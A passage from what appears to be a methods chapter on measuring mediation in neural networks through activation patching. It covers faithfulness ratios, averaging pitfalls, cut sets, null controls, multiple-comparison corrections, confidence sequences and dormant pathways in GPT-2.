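Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 4.0. If denoising a component raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 0.2, its denoising fraction is 1.2/4.0, or 30%. If noising it lowers the clean run's logit difference to 2.0, its noising fraction is 1.0/4.0, or 25%. The gap between the two fractions is the interaction divided by the total effect.

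The names of these fractions also vary between papers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a trigger that switches a model's output from English to French, calls the denoising fraction "recovery" and the noising fraction "mitigation". *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches in both directions and reports only the average. The average doesn't show how components interact, because a component that could produce the whole output alone, one that needed a partner to produce anything, and one that simply supplied half the output would all score 50%.

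### Averaging over prompts

Small total effects can dominate an average. Take two prompts and one patch:

| Prompt | Total effect | Patch effect | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 150% |

The mean of the two fractions is 87.5%, whereas dividing the mean patch effect by the mean total effect gives 1.3/4.2, or 31%. The model hardly shows the behaviour on prompt B, but the mean of ratios gives that prompt as much weight as prompt A. The ratio of means weights each prompt by its total effect, so prompt B has little influence. A slightly negative total effect distorts the mean of ratios even more. For example, a patch effect of 0.3 and a total effect of −0.1 give a fraction of −300%.

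Both calculations are called faithfulness, the usual term for how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a ratio of averages, while *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses an average of ratios. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a third rule, which weights each score by its absolute value so that near-zero scores do not dilute strong ones. For the two fractions above, this rule gives 132%.

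In real data, a ratio of means and a mean of per-prompt ratios can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of means and reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

In a ratio of means, errors in opposite directions cancel. If two prompts have equal total effects and mediated fractions of 150% and 50%, the ratio is 100%, even though the patch doesn't reproduce the behaviour correctly on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in the IOI circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They argue that a circuit's score should also vary little between prompts, and recommend reporting the worst cases along with the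 average.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the same warning about a version of their proportion explained that averages before taking the absolute error, because a hypothesis's errors can cancel in the average and make it look better than it is. Averaging first can also be useful for removing an unrelated preference. For example, a model answering which of two animals is bigger may also favour the more common name. Adding matched prompts that ask which is smaller cancels that preference, so the components responsible for it no longer appear important.

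### Fractions that exceed 100% or do not add up

A mediated fraction can be below 0% or above 100% because components can have opposing effects. Suppose one group of heads raises the logit difference by 5 and everything else lowers it by 1. The total effect is 4, so the mediated fraction is 125% for the heads and −25% for the rest. In the IOI circuit, corrupting the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, so the circuit's noising fraction is 129%. In the study of language switching, a mitigation above 100% means the patch pushed the French tokens below their level without the trigger.

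Fractions for several components need not sum to 100%. If head A's only role is to pass a signal to head B, and head B passes it to the output, restoring either head restores the whole behaviour, so each scores 100% and the sum is 200%, even in a linear network. When components back each other up, the sum can fall below 100%, because each can have a noising fraction of 0%.

Some studies clip each fraction to the range from 0 to 1, which hides all these problems. For example, a fraction of 129% caused by opposing heads becomes 100%. Raising negative fractions to 0 also biases averages upwards. If patching an irrelevant component moves the output by +40% of the total effect on half the prompts and −40% on the other half, the true average is 0%, but the clipped average is 20%.

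### The cut-set problem

A researcher can always obtain a mediated fraction of 100% by replacing the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position from the first difference between the prompts onwards. Every later layer then works from the donor's state, so the output is the donor's output. This would happen even in a transformer with random weights, because the residual stream at one layer is what graph theorists call a cut set, meaning that every route from the prompt to the answer passes through it. The result therefore does not help locate the pathway responsible for the behaviour.

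Much smaller sites can also be cut sets. If the prompts differ in one token, replacing the stream at that token before the first layer has the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The stream at the final token after the last layer is also a cut set, as in Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment. Any search that includes one of these sites and reports the highest fraction will return 100%, whatever the network does in between.

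Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a paper on machine consciousness from September 2026, reports a maximum of this kind. The experiment covered eight open models. Each pair of runs had the same prompt and the same six-token continuation, and differed only in the token between them, which was one or the other of the model's two likeliest choices. Khadangi replaced the whole residual stream entering one layer, at selected positions, with the stream from the other run, and computed

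$$M = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(1 - \frac{J_{\text{patch}}}{J_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

where $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of two runs differ and is zero if they are identical. $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value before the patch and $J_{\text{patch}}$ its value afterwards. The reported figure is the highest $M$ over all layers and tested positions, averaged over four or eight prompts. It was 1.000 in seven models and 0.985 in the eighth, Zamba2-1.2B, which is not a pure transformer.

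The inputs to these runs differ in a single token. If the search includes that token's position, a patch before the first layer exchanges one token for the other, and in an ordinary transformer $M$ equals 1 by construction. The pattern across layers is consistent with this: mediation was concentrated in the early layers and approached zero towards the last ones. Khadangi cautions that the maximum shows only that a strong causal route exists, not that every layer takes part equally. But the total effect had already shown that the output depends on the token, so some route between them must exist.

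Clipping matters less in this case than the maximum does. A divergence cannot be negative, so $M$ cannot exceed 1 even without clipping, and clipping only hides patches that moved the two runs further apart.

In a more informative experiment in the same paper, Khadangi looked for minimal transplants that still recover 80% of the effect. Khadangi divided the layers of three transformers into groups of neighbours, transplanted the stored attention states of different combinations of groups, and kept the combinations from which no group could be dropped without falling below 80%. These contained 61% of the layers on average when there were two groups, and 40% when there were six. Part of that fall is automatic, since with two equal groups no combination can be smaller than half the network. The result still gives a rough size for the site, which a maximum of 1.000 does not.

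One remedy is to report how the fraction grows with the size of the site. The *MIB* benchmark does this by measuring faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, and it summarises the curve with two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and is higher for methods that find helpful components. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so its best value is 0. The benchmark separates the two because earlier studies had used a single ratio both to find components that improve performance and to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The definition of size also matters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, treats including a component as including all its outgoing connections.

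Heads and other components that work against the right answer are a problem for both CPR and CMD. A circuit that leaves out such heads can outperform the full model and earn a CPR above 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related problem with CMD. A method that correctly identifies strong negative components adds them to its circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens the method's score.

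### What counts as 0% and 100%

The fraction also depends on which values count as 0% and 100%. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, so 0% meant no preference between the names. The formulas at the start of this section place 0% at the corrupted run. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch scores 50% on Wang and colleagues' scale and 75% on the other.

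A very high loss in the corrupted run inflates the fraction that any hypothesis appears to explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this for models that are usually right and confident, because a counterfactual input makes them confidently wrong. Suppose a model chooses among four answers with a loss of 0.1, and the counterfactual input raises the loss to 10. A hypothesis that leaves an error of 1.0 explains 1 − 1.0/9.9, or 90%. They suggest using the loss from a uniform guess as the baseline. With four answers that loss is 1.39, and the same hypothesis explains only 22%.

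The score also depends on how the rest of the network is removed. To test the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues left its heads intact at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied this test one choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
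|---|---|
| Replace the signals on individual connections instead of whole outputs | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when replacing connections |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that name the correct person second, not first | Higher |

The first result is the most awkward. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so replacing the other connections at those positions tests their hypothesis most closely. The median score in that test was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

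The mediated fraction also depends on the direction of the test. A researcher can start from the clean run and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or start from the corrupted run and restore the circuit's components. The results can differ, even though both tests appear to measure whether the circuit is sufficient. A restored component sends its clean output to every later component, including along connections outside the circuit, so the fraction from the restoration test can include effects carried by those connections.

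Some choices have no correct answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, which implies that the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, and this implies that it does not belong. Earlier researchers had judged three search methods against the circuit that zeroing implies, although the methods replaced activations with ones from other inputs. Once adjusted to test connections, all three methods perfectly recovered the circuit that replacement implies.

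The higher-scoring of two circuits may not even be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) built competitors of equal size by swapping some components of reference circuits for others. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed substantially worse on new prompts. This happened whether the researchers replaced activations with zeros, with averages or, as is standard, with activations from other prompts.

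### The proportion mediated in statistics

Statisticians call the same ratio the proportion mediated, and have long known that it is unstable. In *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures*, Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer (1995) simulated data with known effects and found that accurate estimates of the proportion required at least 500 cases. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect did not stabilise until there were 2,000 cases.

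In later simulations, reported in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017) tested 320 combinations of effects and sample sizes, repeating each 1,000 times. When the direct effect was small or zero, the two ratios were badly biased more often than the other measures, even with 500 or 1,000 cases. Larger samples did not reliably narrow the ratios' confidence intervals.

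*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published work, found that over a third of the studies it covered reported the proportion mediated, and that 21 papers did so with fewer than 500 participants. The review also notes that the proportion can be large when the underlying effects are too small to matter. Kenny (2025), in an online guide to mediation, advises computing the proportion only if the standardised total effect is at least 0.2 in either direction. He also cites a case in which the mediator explained only 56% of the total effect, although the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. A non-significant direct effect is therefore poor evidence that the mediator carries the whole effect.

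The main alternative, the partially standardised indirect effect, does not use the total effect. It is $ab/s_Y$, where $a$ is the effect of the cause on the mediator, $b$ is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and $s_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. It gives the indirect effect in standard deviations of the outcome, and it had little bias in most of the simulations by Miočević and colleagues. Preacher and Kelley proposed dividing the indirect effect by the largest indirect effect the data would allow, but critics showed that this measure can rank effects in the wrong order. Lachowicz, Preacher and Kelley (2018) later modified an existing measure for use in more kinds of mediation model and added a correction for its bias.

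The sample sizes in this literature do not apply directly to networks, because a statistician estimates $a$ and $b$ from noisy differences between people, while a researcher can measure the patch effect and the total effect exactly on every prompt. A small denominator is still a danger, though, and the patch effect can still be expressed in standard deviations of the outcome instead. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, a patch effect of 1.2 is 0.8 standard deviations, however small the total effect is.

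### Subtracting the null

Even a well-computed fraction includes whatever a matched null would also produce. The null-adjusted fraction removes that part:

$$F_{\text{specific}} = \frac{\text{patch effect} - \text{average null effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

With a total effect of 4.0, a patch effect of 1.2 and an average null effect of 0.9, the raw fraction is 30%. The null accounts for 22.5 percentage points of this, which leaves 7.5%. Reporting only the raw fraction would overstate the specific contribution fourfold. The excess of 0.3 is also 25% of the patch effect, but that figure describes how specific the patch is, not its share of the behaviour.

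A harmful null raises the fraction instead. With an average null effect of −0.4, it would be 1.6/4.0, or 40%. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, replacing the activation for a word's new meaning with one from another item made average recovery negative in all five models. The difference between the matched patch and this control ranged from 1.54 to 5.26 times the total effect. The matched activation cannot carry five times the behaviour, and much of the difference is damage from the control, which lowered the logit of the right answer by 6.3 to 15.1 more than the matched patch did.

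Plotting the patch and the null separately exposes such damage. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, plots success rates for matching and mismatched donors and tabulates the paired difference with an interval. In one model, with eight candidate answers, the difference at two of the tested layers was 0.10, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.30. The matching donor added little at those layers, and even that small advantage is uncertain.

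### What to report beside a fraction

A percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. For the patch in the last example, a usable report would add:

- The outcomes in their original units: 3.0 logits in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.2 after denoising, with the corresponding figure for noising.
- The averaging rule, the smallest total effect a prompt needed for inclusion, and the spread of the unclipped fractions across prompts.
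- The size of the site in components, layers and token positions, and whether it forms a cut set.
- The replacement value, and what the researcher did with the rest of the network.
- The average null effect of 0.9 and the specific excess of 0.3, each with an interval, and the number of sites searched before this one.
- How often the model's answer changed. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports this next to the fraction for questions with answers A and B, and counts a change only if the two labels together keep at least 30% of the probability. This excludes patches that simply wreck the output.

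## How sampling and searching affect the result

Repeating a run with the same prompts and settings gives the same mediated fraction, but a different sample of prompts or a different setting might give a different one. This matters because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a behaviour in general. The result is also likely to be too favourable if they tried many sites and reported the best one.

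### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | Do more prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which names and templates are in the sample | Yes |
| Corruption | Which wrong name or random noise replaces the original word | Yes, if each prompt gets a new draw |
| Settings | Averaging effects over prompts or taking their median | No |
| Random seeds | The order in which a search tests connections | No, the search itself has to be repeated |

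In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the effect of patching a connection in GPT-2 small varies across prompts, using the IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects by attribution patching.

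Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But when a search keeps only the connections above a cut-off, a small change in the data can move many borderline connections in or out of the circuit.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and reran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 score 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average over pairs of circuits.

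| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight combinations reaches it. New datasets from the same source gave more similar circuits (0.79 on average) than bootstrap datasets did (0.56), although a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits failed to match the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% with new datasets, so the two tests probably differed in more than the sampling. A circuit that fails to match the model on two thirds of prompts is also a poor explanation of it, so we can learn little from its instability about circuits that do match the model.

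The search settings also affected the resulting circuit. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search returned circuits of 10 to 33 connections, and one of these circuits overlapped little with the study's median circuit (Jaccard index 0.086). Yet for six of the seven circuits, the output differed from the model's on 19% to 20% of prompts.

Circuits with little overlap can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They grouped tokens into frequency bands, from common to rare, and searched for circuits three times per band in each of five Pythia models, obtaining 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands differed in their connections. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and in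 the four larger models a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Makou and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the method detected the difference in all six. A low Jaccard index is therefore a reason to test each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

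### Untrained networks as a null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in the study of artificial neural networks, citing work in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and interchange interventions all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

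The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative, such as "a network that has learned nothing would give the same result". The researcher makes many copies of the network with random weights, applies the whole method to each, and ranks the original network's score among theirs. The researcher then calculates the p-value as for a matched null.

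In one test, researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of this information, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

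Other alternatives address narrower questions. To test what the layers of Pythia-160M add to its knowledge of geography, researchers kept its trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places. A probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. A researcher can also randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random or use an early training checkpoint. None of these requires retraining the network, and some need only one forward pass.

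An untrained network is a less useful control for patching than for probing. It can't do the task, so the total effect is usually close to zero and the mediated fraction means little. But it can reveal results that follow from the architecture alone, such as the 100% mediated fraction from replacing the whole residual stream at one layer.

More data doesn't help when several explanations make the same predictions. For the earlier network that outputs the larger of $M$ and $B$, a circuit with only $M$, one with only $B$, and one with both all reproduce every output. Interventions on single components can distinguish them. On the corrupted prompt, where both are 0, setting $M$ to 1 raises the real output to 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. When no such experiment is available, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

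### The cost of scanning many heads

Suppose a researcher patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and tests each effect at the 5% level. If no head matters, the expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05, or about 7. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. Testing each head at 15 token positions would raise the expected number to 108.

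The largest effect in a scan also tends to be an overestimate. If every true effect is zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 logits, the largest of 144 independent estimates will be about 0.13 logits on average.

A scan can still find real components. Zhang and Nanda used a cut-off of two standard deviations, which would flag six or seven of 144 heads if the effects were normally distributed, yet every head they detected belonged to the known IOI circuit. A new behaviour has no known circuit to check against, so the researcher needs another safeguard.

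The simplest way to correct for testing many heads is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, 0.05 becomes about 0.00035, or 1 in 2,880. A rank p-value needs at least 2,879 nulls per head to get that low. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, because an estimate must lie about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported heads instead of trying to prevent any.

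### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

A researcher can instead use one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to measure their effect. The second measurement avoids the selection bias, and only the chosen heads need testing on the second set. Splitting the original prompts in half makes the standard error of that measurement about 41% larger than it would be with all of them.

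Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. Huang used 100 prompts to find the five heads whose removal most reduced the log probability of the right word, then measured the effect of removing these heads on 100 new prompts. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

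The evidence supports an effect of the chosen heads on copying, but not one specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying, which left 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger run planned in advance, the figure for the chosen heads fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

Testing on new prompts can't reveal every error, because a bug in the code can produce the same wrong result on new data. Huang began with existing code that was supposed to remove one head, but it deleted numbers after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs. Its results were almost unrelated to the correct ones (a correlation of 0.057), and the faulty and corrected versions had no heads in common among their top five.

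The two sets of prompts may also be too similar. Huang drew both from the same template and word list, so the test covers new combinations of words but not new kinds of sentence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses different names and sentence templates for choosing heads, constructing the replacement activations and measuring the final effect.

### Applying the same search to the nulls

A third remedy is to run the same search on the nulls. If the real result is the largest effect among 144 heads, the researcher scrambles the variable under test, scans all 144 heads again and records the largest effect. Repeating this 99 times gives a fair comparison for the real result, but requires 100 searches instead of one. Random circuits, like those of Shi and colleagues, are a reference for one fixed circuit, so they don't account for the search that found it.

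Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied this method to a search for up to 12 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and they measured how much the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two unrelated words. In each null run, they randomly swapped the labels "many Bs" and "few Bs" within pairs of prompts, then repeated the entire search. The real search scored 2.69, and none of the 99 null searches scored as high (p = 0.01).

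This null was easy to beat because the score can't exceed the total effect, and randomly swapping labels in 96 pairs typically shrinks the total effect to about a tenth of its size. The test therefore rules out the possibility that the search found structure in noise, but not that many other sets of heads would have done as well. In an earlier run that addressed this second possibility, deleting the chosen heads removed 87% of the effect, while deleting random heads from the same layers removed 7%.

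Li and colleagues could run the label-swapping test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. The other three orderings allow only one prompt for each number of Bs, so a batch of 96 contains the same prompt 96 times. Repeating a deterministic run adds no information about other prompts, even if it makes the error bars look smaller.

### Stopping early and sampling adaptively

Watching a result accumulate and stopping when it looks good is another form of searching. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher checks it after every hundred prompts, the chance that it excludes the true value at least once is higher than 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a method that remains valid under repeated checking.

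The first step is to state what the claim averages over: a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$. Each trial draws an input $X$ and an intervention $I$ and produces a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, such as a clipped denoising fraction. The quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)]$$

For a claim about one set of heads, $\Pi$ always selects that set. For a claim about swapping random units between two runs, $\Pi$ includes the probability of swapping each unit, so changing that probability changes the claim.

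The second step is to replace the single interval with a confidence sequence, which has one interval for every possible sample size. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain $\theta$ at once, so the researcher can stop at any point. The simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$ among the sample sizes:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \text{margin}_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

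The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 trials, the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 from the corresponding formula for a fixed sample size. Correcting for a scan of 144 heads would widen the ±0.070 margin only to ±0.078.

A more efficient version tests each candidate value $m$ of the mean with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the method rejects any $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 quickly for wrong values of $m$. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, the margin after 2,000 trials was about ±0.005.

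The third step allows the researcher to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A fixed share of the draws, say 70%, still comes from $\Pi$, and the rest come from any distribution $\tilde q$ chosen from earlier results. Each score then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{0.7\,\Pi(I) + 0.3\,\tilde q(I)}$$

If an intervention has a probability of 1% under $\Pi$ and 50% under $\tilde q$, it is sampled 15.7% of the time and gets a weight of 0.064. The weighted average still estimates $\theta$, and no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

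Asiaee tested whether compressed versions of a small image classifier behaved like the original when matching internal units were swapped in both. One compressed version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this network agreed with the original 99% of the time. The gambler version of the test needed 64 trials to establish agreement of at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. When the chance of swapping was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and no compressed network reached 90%.

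Adaptive sampling brought little benefit. In one test, showing that a network's agreement was below 70% took a median of 88 trials with ordinary sampling and 118 with the better adaptive method. Showing that agreement was at least 90% took medians of 1,217 and 1,708 trials, respectively. The intervals contained the true value at least as often as stated across 500 runs per setting, including runs that checked after every 10 trials and stopped at the first apparent exclusion.

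In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads and found average recoveries of 96% to 97%. About 100 to 120 trials were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90% for each circuit. The intervals around these averages cover only the sampling error in a clipped average, so even a precise estimate of 96% still needs a matched null.

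## Effects through unused routes, and routes hidden by backups

A patch can change the output through a route that the network does not use in normal runs, which makes an uninvolved component look like a mediator. Other components can also compensate for the patch and leave the output almost unchanged, so that a real mediator goes undetected. Exposing either error takes a different kind of experiment, not more prompts, because the measured effect is real and more prompts will only confirm it.

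### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

Many studies patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If $h$ is the recipient's activation, $h'$ the donor's, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can change the behaviour even when applied to a component that normally plays no part in it. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is 0 on every natural input.

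Patching along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$ switches the output. The activations differ by $(2,0)$, whose component along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$ and produces $(0,1)$.

Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole activation doesn't change it either, because $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ produce the same output. Patching along $v$ changes the output only because $v$ combines a coordinate that differs between the prompts with one that can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the first axis, the patch moves the second coordinate in proportion to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is greatest at 45°. A search for the most effective direction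 therefore favours an equal mixture of the two.

### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI task with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction whose patch best produces a desired output. The two prompts in each pair had the same right answer and differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. The S-inhibition heads mainly signal which position to avoid, so transplanting that signal should steer the name movers to the wrong name.

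They learned one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer cannot affect anything later. As a check, they removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions, and the part of the residual stream direction that does not affect the name movers' queries.

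The table gives the fall in the logit difference, with the share of flipped answers in brackets. A fall of 100% removes the preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it.

| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% (0.0%) | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) |
| Residual stream | 123.6% (54.8%) | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

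The MLP direction behaves like the two-dimensional example. Most of its effect disappears when the ignored part is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In natural runs, the MLP's output hardly varies along the direction that steers the name movers, but it varies clearly after the patch.

The researchers also learned a direction in a stand-in MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did, so the effect seems to come from the MLP's position between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers rather than from anything the MLP learned. The residual stream direction passed the same checks. In normal runs, the S-inhibition heads write to that direction, while the layer 8 MLP does not.

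A second experiment used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For each pair, the researchers learned an MLP direction that changed the answer to one prompt into the answer to the other. Again, the effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch has an equivalent rank-one edit to the MLP's output weights, the kind of edit some methods use to change what a model recalls. An edit can therefore change how a model recalls a fact even in a layer that does not store it. This may explain an earlier finding that such edits work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited layer.

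They expect dormant pathways to be common because an unused MLP between two communicating components still receives their signal, and its large hidden layer usually contains some direction that can imitate that signal at the MLP's output. The argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the effect only on two tasks and in two GPT-2 models.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and question the test behind it. They argue that a direction the network uses can still have a part that later layers ignore.

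Their example is a small network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, carried by the third value. The true direction is $(0,0,1)$, and its component along the output weights $(0,2,1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the true direction gives an output of 5, while patching with only that component gives 1.8. The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, an 80% loss that makes a true mediator appear to fail the test.

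This result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they say this makes the problem worse. But in their example, rescaling removes the problem, because the patched state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for a direction through the two idle hidden values. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same remaining part after rescaling. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

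Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a patch in one component could hardly flip the answer alone. In the factual experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may amount to "give this answer". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

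The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching succeeded on 70% of prompts when done in the residual stream and 4% when done in the MLP. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper.

The remaining disagreement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A dormant pathway does affect how the network responds to intervention, so finding one may be useful to someone who only wants to control the output. But a claim of mediation is about the route that carries the effect in normal runs, and for that claim a dormant pathway is a false positive.

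### States that natural inputs never produce

Patching a network into an unnatural state can activate dormant pathways, among other effects. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a state is harmless depends on the claim being made. Suppose only the sign of a coordinate affects the output. Changing the coordinate from 3 to 1 may create a combination of values that no input produces, but the output stays the same. The change could still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer, which may respond to the coordinate's size as well as its sign.

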